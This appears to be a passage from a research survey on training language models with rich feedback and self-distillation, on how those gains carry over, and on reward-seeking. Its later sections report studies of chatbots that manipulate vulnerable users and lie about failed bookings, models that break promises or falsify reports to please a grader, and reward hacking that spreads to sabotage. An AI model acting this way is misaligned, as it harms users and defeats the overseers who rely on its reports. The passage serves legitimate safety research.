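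A false verdict can harm a model's answers even without training. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) reports that GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-5.2 each abandoned about 30 percent of their correct answers when told those answers were wrong. Adding a critique based on the benchmark's own information cut this to 6 percent for GPT-4 Turbo and 14 percent for GPT-5.2. When the critique didn't say whether the answer was right, neither model abandoned any correct answers. Each figure comes from only about 49 cases, but the results suggest that the verdict can do more harm than the explanation.

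Training on critiques could make this worse. In *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) warn that models trained to act on critiques may learn to follow them even when the critiques are wrong. They call for tests with deliberately misleading feedback, and for records of where feedback came from so that a system can decide how far to trust it. None of the training experiments above gave a model conflicting critics or labeled each critique with its author, so they did not test whether a model that knew the source of each critique would learn to discount an unreliable critic.

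## Self-distillation from feedback, and whether its gains carry over

Some tasks produce written feedback without a critic. A program that crashes, for example, returns an error message and often the input that caused the crash. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck et al., 2026) introduces a method for training on such messages, called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). Song and colleagues' version of self-distillation trained the model on revised answers, whereas SDPO keeps the original answer and uses the feedback to identify which of its tokens were mistakes.

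### How a model rescores its own answer

The model first answers a question $x$ and receives feedback $f$, which can be an error message, a correct answer that the model wrote in another attempt, or both. The trainer then adds the feedback to the prompt and has the model recompute the probability of every token in the answer it already wrote. The model with the feedback in its prompt is the teacher, and the model without it is the student. Training moves the student's predictions toward the teacher's at each position:

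$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})\big).$$

The trainer treats the teacher's side as fixed, because the teacher could otherwise drift toward the student and learn to ignore the feedback. Rescoring is much faster than generating text, so the method adds little computation.

The update is a policy gradient with a separate advantage for each possible next token $v$. Here it is beside the advantage from GRPO, in the version that doesn't divide by the standard deviation:

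$$A^{\mathrm{GRPO}}_{i,t} = r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G), \qquad A^{\mathrm{SDPO}}_{i,t}(v) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, f_i, y_{i,<t})}{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{i,<t})}.$$

In one example, Qwen3-8B had to write a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. It wrote `range(1, n + 1)`, and the feedback was "Don't include n." Python's `range` excludes its second argument, so the mistake is the `+ 1`. The teacher's predictions matched the student's for most of the answer and differed where the range needed to change.

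If the student gives the plus sign a probability of 0.9 and the teacher gives it 0.09, the plus sign gets an advantage of −2.3. If the student gives a closing bracket at that point a probability of 0.05 and the teacher gives it 0.85, the bracket gets an advantage of +2.8, although the model never wrote it there. Under GRPO, every token in the answer would get the same advantage, which would be zero if every answer in the group had failed.

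### The coding results

Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 programming contest problems. SDPO raised accuracy from 27.9 to 48.8 percent, while GRPO reached 41.2 percent, and it matched GRPO's final accuracy after generating a quarter as many answers. But SDPO was only slightly ahead of GRPO on the smaller Qwen3 models and fell behind it on Qwen2.5-1.5B, probably because a weak model can't work out from an error message what it did wrong.

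Error messages and correct answers helped in different ways. After 60 training steps, accuracy was 39.9 percent with error messages alone, 42.6 percent with the model's own correct answers alone, and 48.3 percent with both.

The most useful ablation averages SDPO's token advantages into one number per answer. The policy then gets the same kind of signal as in GRPO, but the number still depends on the content of the feedback. This version clearly beat GRPO. Giving each token its own number worked better, and scoring the 100 most likely alternatives at each position as well worked best. Richer information and more precise placement of credit both helped here, whereas the experiments with labeled errors couldn't separate the two effects.

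But all of these figures come from the problems the model had trained on. Training used half of each problem's tests, and the evaluation used the full set. On four held-out benchmarks of instruction following, open-ended requests and general knowledge, the average was 43.5 before training, 42.4 after SDPO and 41.8 after GRPO. The coding practice didn't improve these other skills on average, though SDPO lowered the score slightly less than GRPO did.

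Training on the test problem is legitimate when the aim is to solve that one problem. Hübotter and colleagues ran SDPO separately on each of nine problems that the untrained model almost never solved. It found a solution within 2,750 attempts in 53.2 percent of cases, compared with 41.5 percent for repeated sampling and 35.6 percent for a conversation that kept earlier feedback in the prompt. Unlike GRPO, SDPO can learn from error messages before its first success.

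### Training problems and new problems

Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, repeated the coding experiment but trained on half of the problems and kept the other half for testing. They used three models, 200 training steps and four runs of each method. The table shows the change in the percentage of problems solved. For the training problems, it counts only tests that the trainer had held back.

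| Model | SDPO, training problems | SDPO, new problems | GRPO, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +18.4 | −2.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.2 | −0.5 | +4.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +16.7 | −9.9 | +2.6 |

Models trained with SDPO learned to solve the training problems, and their programs usually passed tests they hadn't seen, which suggests that they weren't exploiting the visible tests. But their skill didn't extend to new problems, and stopping earlier wouldn't have helped much. After 80 steps, about the length of the original runs, SDPO led GRPO on the training problems but trailed it on new ones with all three models. On the Qwen models, GRPO also overtook SDPO on the training problems after about 160 steps.

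Each half contains only about 65 problems, so this is a hard test of generalization. But GRPO trained on the same problems with less information about each answer, and it still improved on new ones.

The second test covered four sciences and tool use. Hübotter and colleagues had reported an average accuracy on these tasks of 70.2 percent for SDPO and 66.6 percent for GRPO, with SDPO's answers less than a third as long. The tasks supply no error messages, so the teacher received a correct answer from the same group instead. Adhinarta and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on one domain at a time and tested it on all five. In the training domain, the two methods had similar average accuracy, 66.1 percent for SDPO and 67.0 percent for GRPO. The next table shows how average accuracy changed in the other four domains.

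| Trained on | SDPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | −12.8 | +1.2 |
| Chemistry | −16.6 | +1.6 |
| Materials science | −7.1 | +1.2 |
| Physics | −12.5 | +0.9 |
| Tool use | +0.9 | −2.1 |

They also compared update directions before any training. A small step should improve results on new problems if it points the same way as the policy gradient computed on those problems. On Qwen3-8B, the similarity between the two directions was +0.12 for GRPO's coding update and −0.17 for SDPO's, on a scale from −1 to 1. SDPO was also less aligned than GRPO on the other two models, though its similarity there was slightly positive. These results fit SDPO's poor transfer, but they describe only the first step of training. Another self-distillation method in the study had negative similarities in math and still raised math scores.

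### Lost expressions of doubt

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, had already found a likely cause in math. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B 100 problems of moderate difficulty. Without help, its answers averaged 13,054 tokens and contained about 183 words expressing doubt, such as "wait," "hmm" and "maybe." With a full correct solution in the prompt, its answers averaged 1,873 tokens and 9 such words.

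A model that is shown the solution can write a short, confident answer, but training a model to write this way when it doesn't have the solution can make it less accurate. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 800 such answers, all of them correct, and its accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 54.8 to 20.2 percent. When they fine-tuned it on 800 correct answers written without help, its accuracy was 51.0 percent.

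Training the model with SDPO on about 14,000 math problems, using a teacher that saw correct solutions, had a similar effect. Performance fell by about 40 percent on AIME 2024 and 15 percent on AMC 2023, an easier contest, while GRPO raised it slightly on both. Showing the teacher only the final write-up of each solution, without the reasoning, made the drop smaller, but the model still did worse than before training.

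To test whether the loss of hesitation caused the drop in accuracy, they penalized ten words of doubt during ordinary GRPO training. Answers became shorter and less accurate, though the drop was smaller than with SDPO. This is decent causal evidence, but the list included "check" and "alternatively," so the penalty may also have discouraged the model from checking its work or trying another method.

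The damage also depended on how varied the training problems were. Kim and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 1, 8, 64, 128 or 512 problems, with its thinking mode turned off. With 128 or fewer, SDPO learned quickly and made answers up to eight times shorter. With 512, it fell behind GRPO even on the training problems. On contest problems outside the training data, SDPO did worst after training on the fewest problems, and it did worse than the original model even after training on the whole collection.

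This helps explain both the early successes and the later failures. The chemistry set has 2,400 questions but only six main types, and the coding set has 131 problems. A model can learn to solve each of these types or problems directly, and it rarely needs to detect its own errors.

### A teacher that has read the solution

In a related method, on-policy self-distillation (OPSD), the teacher reads a reference solution written in advance. Zhao and colleagues (2026) reported that it improved math performance in Qwen3 models, which can answer directly or think at length first. Their student answered directly, while the teacher had the solution and had thinking turned on.

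Adhinarta and colleagues varied these two advantages separately and measured Qwen3-8B's average score on three math contests when it answered directly. The model scored 19.3 before this training.

| Solution shown to the teacher | Teacher thinking on | Teacher thinking off |
|---|---|---|
| The right one | 33.1 | 19.5 |
| None | 44.6 | 20.4 |
| One for a different problem | 33.2 | 19.1 |

The student improved only when the teacher was in thinking mode, and it did best when the teacher was given no solution. It learned to think at length even when thinking was supposed to be off, and many of its answers contained a stray marker that normally closes the thinking section. The gain came from a habit the model already had, not from the content of the solutions.

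A student can also learn to refer to information it doesn't have. Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) call this information leakage in *Self-Distilled RLVR*. One model trained with OPSD rejected its own calculation because "the reference solution says" something else, although its prompt contained no such solution. Such references became more frequent over 100 training steps. Accuracy peaked within the first 10 to 20 steps and then declined.

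Their explanation begins with a gap that training can't close. If $R$ is the teacher's private information and $Y_t$ the next token, the OPSD loss splits into two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{OPSD}} = \mathcal{L}^* + I(Y_t; R \mid X, Y_{<t}).$$

The first part, $\mathcal{L}^*$, measures how far the student is from the average of the teacher's predictions over all the solutions the teacher might have been given. The second is the mutual information, which measures how much the teacher's next token depends on the particular solution. Suppose half of the reference solutions to a problem use algebra and half use geometry, and the teacher always starts with the method in the solution it is given. A student that isn't given the solution minimizes its loss by choosing each method half the time, but that loss is still $\log 2$, about 0.69, and more training can't reduce it.

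That leftover loss is a constant, so it doesn't change the average gradient. But each training example still pushes the student toward one particular solution. Yang and colleagues argue that these pushes don't fully cancel out and that the student gradually learns to guess the hidden information from the question. The theorem proves only that the gap exists, and the evidence that it causes the leakage is the pattern of early gains followed by decline.

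### Credit for delayed effects

Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, identify another weakness of SDPO. It compares the student and teacher one token at a time and doesn't account for how an early token can lead to a part of the answer where the two disagree strongly.

They prove that this can matter using a task with two choices, each between a, b and c. The reward is 1 if the first choice is b and 0 otherwise. The student and teacher both make the first choice at random, and their probabilities for the second choice also match unless the first choice was a. In that case, the teacher picks b about 73 percent of the time, which the student can't copy because its design forces it to pick b and c equally often.

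At the first choice the two agree, so token-by-token training changes nothing and the student keeps earning 1/3 on average. The full gradient also counts the disagreement that follows from choosing a, which is at least $\log 2$ however well the student adjusts. If $p$ is the probability of choosing a first, the student then minimizes

$$p\log(3p) + (1-p)\log\frac{3(1-p)}{2} + p\log 2.$$

The minimum is at $p = 1/5$. The other two choices get 2/5 each, so the average reward rises to 2/5.

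The example shows that local credit can miss something useful, but it doesn't show that the full gradient is always better. Neither update uses the reward. If *a* had been the rewarded choice, the full gradient would have lowered the average from 1/3 to 1/5.

Even with a single choice, moving toward a better teacher can make the student worse at first. The last column of the next table shows the student after a small step of an idealized SDPO update.

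| Action | Reward | Student | Teacher | Student after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| Mediocre | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| Bad | 0 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Average reward | | 0.275 | 0.325 | 0.256 |

The update mainly lowers the probability of the mediocre action, which the student chooses nine times as often as the teacher does, and most of that probability moves to the bad action. Training the student until it matches this teacher would still raise the reward to 0.325, but in practice the teacher usually changes as the student does.

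Their alternative, DistIL, adapts DAgger, an older imitation method in which an expert shows what it would do in the situations the learner reaches. In DistIL the expert is a teacher $\pi_T$ that supplies probabilities instead of a single action. The student $\pi_\theta$ minimizes the cross-entropy $-\sum_v \pi_T(v)\log\pi_\theta(v)$, and the updates for earlier tokens also account for later disagreement between student and teacher. Under idealized conditions, a small step moves the student straight toward the teacher. In the table above, moving a tenth of the way to the teacher would raise the reward from 0.275 to 0.28.

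Agrawal and colleagues trained on 738 very hard math problems with reference solutions and tested on five sets of other problems. Qwen3-4B averaged 55.8 before training, 56.1 with SDPO, 57.1 with OPSD and 58.5 with DistIL. For Qwen3-8B, the averages in the same order were 66.4, 67.3, 67.4 and 68.0. GRPO learned nothing because the models never solved a training problem. These gains suggest that self-distillation can help on new problems. But the figures come from the best checkpoint in the first 100 steps, so they would not show a later decline like the one Yang and colleagues saw.

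### Repairs to the teacher's role

Yang and colleagues let the reward decide whether an answer's tokens become more or less probable, and let the teacher adjust only by how much. Their method, RLSD, multiplies the GRPO advantage $A$ by a weight for each token:

$$\hat A_t = A\,\Big[(1-\lambda) + \lambda\;\mathrm{clip}\big(w_t,\,0.8,\,1.2\big)\Big], \qquad w_t = \left(\frac{\pi_T(y_t)}{\pi_\theta(y_t)}\right)^{\mathrm{sign}(A)}.$$

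Tokens the teacher favors get a larger reward in a correct answer and a smaller penalty in a wrong one. The teacher's weight on each token is always positive, so it can't turn a penalty into a reward.

An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model that reads images and text averaged 51.5 on five separate benchmarks before training, 52.7 after training with SDPO, 53.9 with GRPO and 56.2 with RLSD. RLSD's gain is surprisingly large given that, with $\lambda$ starting at 0.5, the teacher could change a token's credit by at most 10 percent, and its influence faded to nothing over the first 50 of 200 steps.

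Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *E²-OPSD*, change what the teacher reads. Instead of the solution to the current problem, it gets a similar problem with its solution, so it has a method to follow but not the answer. The student also changes how it follows the teacher. It spreads its predictions out when they are more concentrated than the teacher's and narrows them when they are less so. The models trained on math problems, and these are their averages on four contests:

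| Method | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 19.5 | 44.5 | 55.7 | 48.6 |
| GRPO | 20.2 | 44.7 | 55.2 | 48.9 |
| SDPO | 19.3 | 45.3 | 54.6 | 49.0 |
| OPSD | 20.0 | 44.6 | 55.6 | 48.5 |
| RLSD | 20.2 | 45.0 | 55.7 | 49.2 |
| E²-OPSD | 20.7 | 48.9 | 57.8 | 50.3 |

In this independent test, RLSD was never more than half a point ahead of GRPO. SDPO did not help much, but it also did not cause the kind of damage Kim and colleagues observed.

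E²-OPSD also outscored the untrained models outside math, by 0.2 to 4.9 points on logic puzzles and 0.5 to 0.8 points on programming. Liu and colleagues didn't report the other methods' results on those tasks, so the repair may not have caused the gains. In an ablation with Qwen3-1.7B, replacing the solution with a similar problem raised OPSD's math average by only 1.4 points, while keeping the solution and changing how the student follows the teacher raised it by 3.0.

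### Rich feedback and imitation

Much of this dispute concerns methods that don't use feedback in the ordinary sense. In the math and science experiments, the teacher read a correct solution, which doesn't comment on the student's answer. E²-OPSD goes further and gives the teacher no information about the current answer. The coding experiments are the main test of error messages, but the teacher could also see a correct program in those experiments.

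The clean coding split shows that more information about each answer doesn't guarantee better generalization. GRPO learned only from test results and improved on new problems, while SDPO also had error messages but didn't improve. The most likely cause is that SDPO imitates its teacher. Its update contains no reward, so it can reinforce tokens in a wrong answer if the teacher favors them, and it copies the teacher's confidence along with its corrections. Song and colleagues weighted each revised answer by its reward, and some of their gains carried over to new kinds of writing.

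The averaged version of SDPO could help settle the question. It keeps the information in the feedback but gives each answer a single number, and it beat GRPO on the training problems. Neither Hübotter and colleagues nor Adhinarta and colleagues report how it performs on new problems.

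## When the model can tell who is judging it or why it was rewarded

Source labels can help a trainer find a faulty evaluator, as they did when Mahmoud and colleagues compared rubric judges. They may not help the model learn the intended aim, because a model that can read the labels may learn to please each judge instead. Most studies of how such labels affect the model change what it knows and leave the reward as a single number, so they don't compare a reward vector with its sum.

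### Users who reward bad advice

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by another language model. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. After each round of conversations, training made well-rated answers more likely and badly rated ones less likely.

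In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about a harmful urge, such as an urge to steal or take drugs. Most users gave good ratings to sound advice, but the rest were easily influenced and preferred encouragement to act on the urge. The chatbot could read a short background text about each user, which hinted that the easily influenced users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and that the others made their own decisions.

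Even when only 2 percent of users were easily influenced, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful urges while giving everyone else appropriate advice. So small a group is enough because training keeps pushing the chatbot toward the little extra reward it can get by treating them differently. Suppose these users reward only encouragement, everyone else rewards only sound advice, and an answer earns 1 if the user rewards it and 0 otherwise. A chatbot that can't tell the groups apart does best by giving everyone sound advice, which earns 0.98 on average, while encouraging everyone earns 0.02. If it can tell them apart, it can earn 1 by giving each group the answer that group rewards.

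Williams and colleagues got the same result when the background text described differences other than gullibility between the two groups. This suggests that any cue that correlates with a kind of feedback can produce the result. An anonymous rater number could be such a cue.

Behavior that depends on the user is also hard to detect. When 2 percent of users were easily influenced, the trained chatbot scored the same as the original on standard tests of flattery and toxicity. Adding safety examples to the training data didn't help much, even when they made up 75 percent of it.

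Williams and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often reduced the harmful behavior, but in a travel-booking setting it changed the form of the deception. Instead of telling users that failed bookings had gone through, as it did without the filter, the chatbot learned to talk them out of their trips.

These 2024 results come from simulated users and small models, although Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also learned harmful behavior when all users rewarded it. Real people may be harder or easier to influence than simulated users.

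Williams and colleagues point out that ordinary RLHF partly protects against this problem. The model usually has no information about the paid annotator who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. A source label in the prompt would remove that protection. Rater-labeled preference learning can keep the label inside the reward model, but a policy that adapts to each person needs some information about them.

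### Measuring whether a model follows its grader

A model that does what its grader rewards behaves just like one that does what its developers intend, as long as the grader and the developers agree. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished these two kinds of model by changing what models believed. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behavior depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

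To change those beliefs, they trained models on invented articles, memos and transcripts that presented a particular claim as true. In one set of documents, OpenAI's automatic code grader rewarded list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python. In another, users preferred ordinary loops. A model trained on both sets had to choose between what the grader rewarded and what users preferred when it wrote code. None of the documents described how AI models behaved, because the model might simply have imitated that behavior.

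An earlier version that described only one party's preference didn't work. Højmark and colleagues had trained one test model to please OpenAI's leadership. After reading that European law preferred list comprehensions, the model concluded that the leadership must agree with the law and started using them. The same could happen with labeled feedback, where learning one evaluator's preferences might change the model's beliefs about another's despite the labels.

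The final method therefore trains two copies of a model on opposite claims. If $R(G_f, D_{\neg f})$ is how often the model uses feature $f$ when the grader prefers it and the developer prefers the alternative, the measured gap is

$$\Delta_f = \mathrm{logit}\,R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \mathrm{logit}\,R(G_{\neg f}, D_f), \qquad \mathrm{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The logit gives more weight to changes near 0 and 100 percent, since a rate already at 95 percent can rise by only 5 points.

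Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, it identified the right party for all three. On three other sets of tasks, the user-pleasing model leaned slightly toward the grader. They attribute this to weak training of that model.

They then applied the method to four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, from a training run that aimed only at capabilities and included no safety training. For each checkpoint, they trained 36 versions, covering three matters of coding style, every pairing of four parties (the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European law) and both directions. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided with the grader more often. Their choices in conflicts between the other parties changed little, so they weren't just more responsive to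 everything they had read. The trend was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

In the most worrying test, which concerned honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could then finish its coding task only by breaking the promise. This table shows how often it broke the promise after training on opposite claims about the grader and OpenAI's leadership. The last column gives the result of applying the formula above to the two rates.

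| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint's behavior depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. It behaved worse than the early checkpoint when the grader rewarded finishing at any cost, but better when the grader rewarded honesty. The 87 percent is also close to how often the late checkpoint broke its promise before it read any documents. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed the same pattern.

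Training a model to cheat on coding tests also increased reward-seeking. Switching the grader's stated preference changed how often gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, used list comprehensions by an average of 33 percentage points before this training and 86 points after it. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, the change rose from 2 points to 15. Højmark and colleagues suggest that developers could repeat the measurement during training as an early warning of reward hacking. Trainers would then be using the model's beliefs about evaluators, although the measurement requires training extra copies of the model.

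The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from one run of one model family. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, and did not find the effect. Olmo may be less reward-seeking, or its training on the documents may not have worked well enough. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their own documents and training extensively, and they warn that this makes a negative result on a new model hard to interpret.

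None of this compares labeled with unlabeled feedback, but the o3 results suggest that hiding labels gives limited protection. A model can often infer what is being graded, for example from the visible tests that tend to come with coding tasks. Højmark and colleagues also cite an Anthropic finding about Claude Opus 4.8. In around 5 percent of sampled training episodes, an internal monitor picked up signs that the model was taking a grader into account, even when neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.

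### Why more varied training could make this worse

Some researchers have borrowed a formula from evolutionary biology to study how habits like this spread. The Price equation splits the change in a trait's average level into two parts:

$$\Delta \bar z = \mathrm{Cov}(w, z) + \mathbb{E}[w\,\Delta z].$$

For a language model, $z$ is how strongly an answer shows the trait, and $w$, which averages 1, is the factor by which training changes that answer's probability. The first term, the covariance of $w$ and $z$, measures selection. Suppose half of a model's answers involve guessing what the grader will check, and training makes those answers 1.2 times as likely and the others 0.8 times as likely. The covariance is 0.1, so the share of answers that involve guessing rises from 50 to 60 percent. The second term measures changes in the trait itself, as when the same answer produces different activity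 inside the updated model.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applied the equation to a model learning school math with GRPO, tracking features of the model's internal activity over 20 training steps. A feature's initial correlation with the reward was associated with the direction of the feature's change, though the size and path of the change varied. A trait can therefore spread because it tends to accompany good answers, even if it doesn't cause them.

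Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues at several organizations, introduces a related framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, with a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favors strategies that work in many environments, including reward-seeking. *Physics of RL*, an earlier post, proposes much the same thing using a simplified mathematical model in which reward-seeking can start out very rare and still become dominant if training is varied enough.

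Suppose a model receives 1,000 updates. If they all come from one kind of task, a trick specific to that task can be reinforced 1,000 times. If they are spread evenly over 100 kinds of task, each task-specific trick can be reinforced only 10 times, but the general strategy of working out what the grader rewards can still be reinforced 1,000 times.

This doesn't imply that more evaluators make a model more reward-seeking. If the same five judges score every answer and the trainer adds up their scores, the model has one fixed target, which it can learn to meet without using any information about who is judging. But if the judge changes from prompt to prompt and a label in the prompt names the judge, reading the label and tailoring the answer to that judge earns reward on every task. That makes it the kind of general strategy that the framework predicts will spread. The prediction is about varied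 environments, however, so extending it to varied judges is a guess that needs testing.

### Telling the model why a behavior was rewarded

The best evidence that labels can improve what a model learns comes from inoculation prompting. The trainer adds a request for the unwanted behavior to the training prompts, then leaves it out when people use the model. The answers and rewards can stay the same, but the request gives the model a reason for the behavior that applies only when someone asks for it.

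Two groups published papers titled *Inoculation Prompting* in October 2025. In one, Wichers and colleagues tested the idea with training that favored answers that were both playful and brief, though they wanted to teach only playfulness. They trained the model on half of a set of 3,372 instructions and tested it on the other half. With neutral training prompts, the model became both playful and brief. When the training prompts asked for brief answers, it became almost as playful but hardly any briefer on ordinary requests.

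One explanation is that the instruction leaves the model less to learn. Suppose a model gives brief answers 20 percent of the time normally and 95 percent when asked to, and every answer in the training data is brief. Training then has to raise the rate by 80 percentage points with neutral prompts, but by only 5 with the instruction. Wichers and colleagues found that the more strongly an instruction produced a trait before training, the less of that trait the model learned.

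The instruction can also be too strong. If it makes the model's answers shorter than those in the training data, training teaches the model to write more than the instruction calls for, which can make its ordinary answers longer than they were before training.

Anthropic used the same approach against reward hacking. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave a model general knowledge of how to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's production training. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in situations unrelated to coding tests, including by attempting sabotage. When the training prompts presented cheating as acceptable, the model still learned to cheat, but the misbehavior no longer spread to unrelated situations.

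The reward was equally flawed in both cases, so the improvement came from what the model could read about the behavior. This supports the claim that an explanation can change the aim a model infers, which is the issue in goal misgeneralization. But the result doesn't show that separate reward channels help, and the explanation doesn't fix the reward, since the model cheated in both cases.

Inoculation also doesn't remove what the model has learned. In the other *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Tan and colleagues trained models to write insecure code, which normally makes them behave badly in unrelated conversations too. During training, the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) described the model as a malicious, evil assistant. Afterward, the models behaved well with an ordinary system prompt or with none, but the prompt "You are evil" easily brought the bad behavior back. "You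 write insecure code" also brought it back to some degree, and even a prompt about writing secure code had an effect.

This is the same kind of learning that Williams and colleagues observed, in which training attaches a harmful behavior to a cue in the model's input. Inoculation works because that cue is usually absent when people use the model, whereas the therapy chatbot was dangerous because easily influenced users show the cue in every conversation. So it matters a lot whether a label used in training, or anything like it, will appear again later. A label such as "the safety team will grade this answer" is risky because the model may behave less safely when the label is missing.

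### Learning which sources to trust

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) studied whether models learn to rely more on some sources than on others, using documents instead of critiques. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, they trained language models on statements defining made-up names, with one of two random strings in front of each statement as a tag. The models also trained on questions and answers about the names. Statements with one tag agreed with those answers, and statements with the other tag did not.

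Suppose the reliable tag comes before a statement that "qev" means Marie Curie, and the model also learns that qev was born in Warsaw. The unreliable tag comes before a statement that "zot" means Isaac Newton, but the model learns that zot was born in Paris. Only the first statement helps the model predict the answers about the word it defines.

In the next stage, the models read new tagged statements about new names, without any questions to show which statements were true. When tested afterward, they made more use of the statements with the reliable tag, even though nothing in the second stage had rewarded them for doing so. The effect tended to be stronger in larger models, and it also appeared in an image-recognition task.

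This is direct evidence that a source label can affect how a model learns, not only how it answers. It suggests that a model could learn to rely more on a careful rater than on a careless one without the developer weighting the raters. But the sources in the experiment supplied facts, not rewards, and the models couldn't gain by pleasing one of them. If a judge is easy to satisfy, following it would raise the reward even if its verdicts were often wrong, so training on its scores might teach the model to rely on it more.

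### A separate reward for a separate report

Rewards can also be kept separate by applying each one to a different piece of text. In OpenAI's work on confessions (December 2025), a model first answers a request and then, when asked, writes a report on whether it followed its instructions. The report is scored only for honesty, and that score doesn't affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheated and admits it keeps any reward it gained by cheating and is also rewarded for the admission.

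If $y$ is the answer and $c$ is the report, the idealized update is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[A_{\text{task}}(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) + A_{\text{honesty}}(y,c)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(c\mid x,y)\big].$$

Each advantage multiplies the probability of only one piece of text. Training on the sum of the two rewards would add two more terms. One would apply the task reward to the report, which makes no difference on average because the answer is already finished when the model writes the report. The other would apply the honesty reward to the answer, which would affect the answers the model learns to give. For example, if the model found it easier to report honestly on simple answers, the sum would push it toward them.

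The task reward must also ignore what the report contains. Suppose a model earns 1 for an answer that uses an undetected shortcut, and another 1 for an honest report. If admitting the shortcut cut the answer's reward to 0, the model would earn 1 in total whether it admitted the shortcut or hid it, and a slightly higher weight on the task reward would favor hiding it. If the task reward ignores the report, the model earns 2 for admitting the shortcut and 1 for hiding it.

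OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on new situations involving false claims, ignored instructions, scheming and reward hacking. When the model misbehaved in its answer, it often admitted this in the report, and training made the reports modestly more honest.

This mainly supports the claim about trainers. The reports give developers another way to find misbehavior, but they don't stop it, because the reward for the answer stays the same. The separation is also incomplete. The same weights produce the answer and the report, so training on reports could change how the model answers. And if the judge of the reports can't recognize a well-hidden shortcut, a report that omits it will get the same reward as an honest one.
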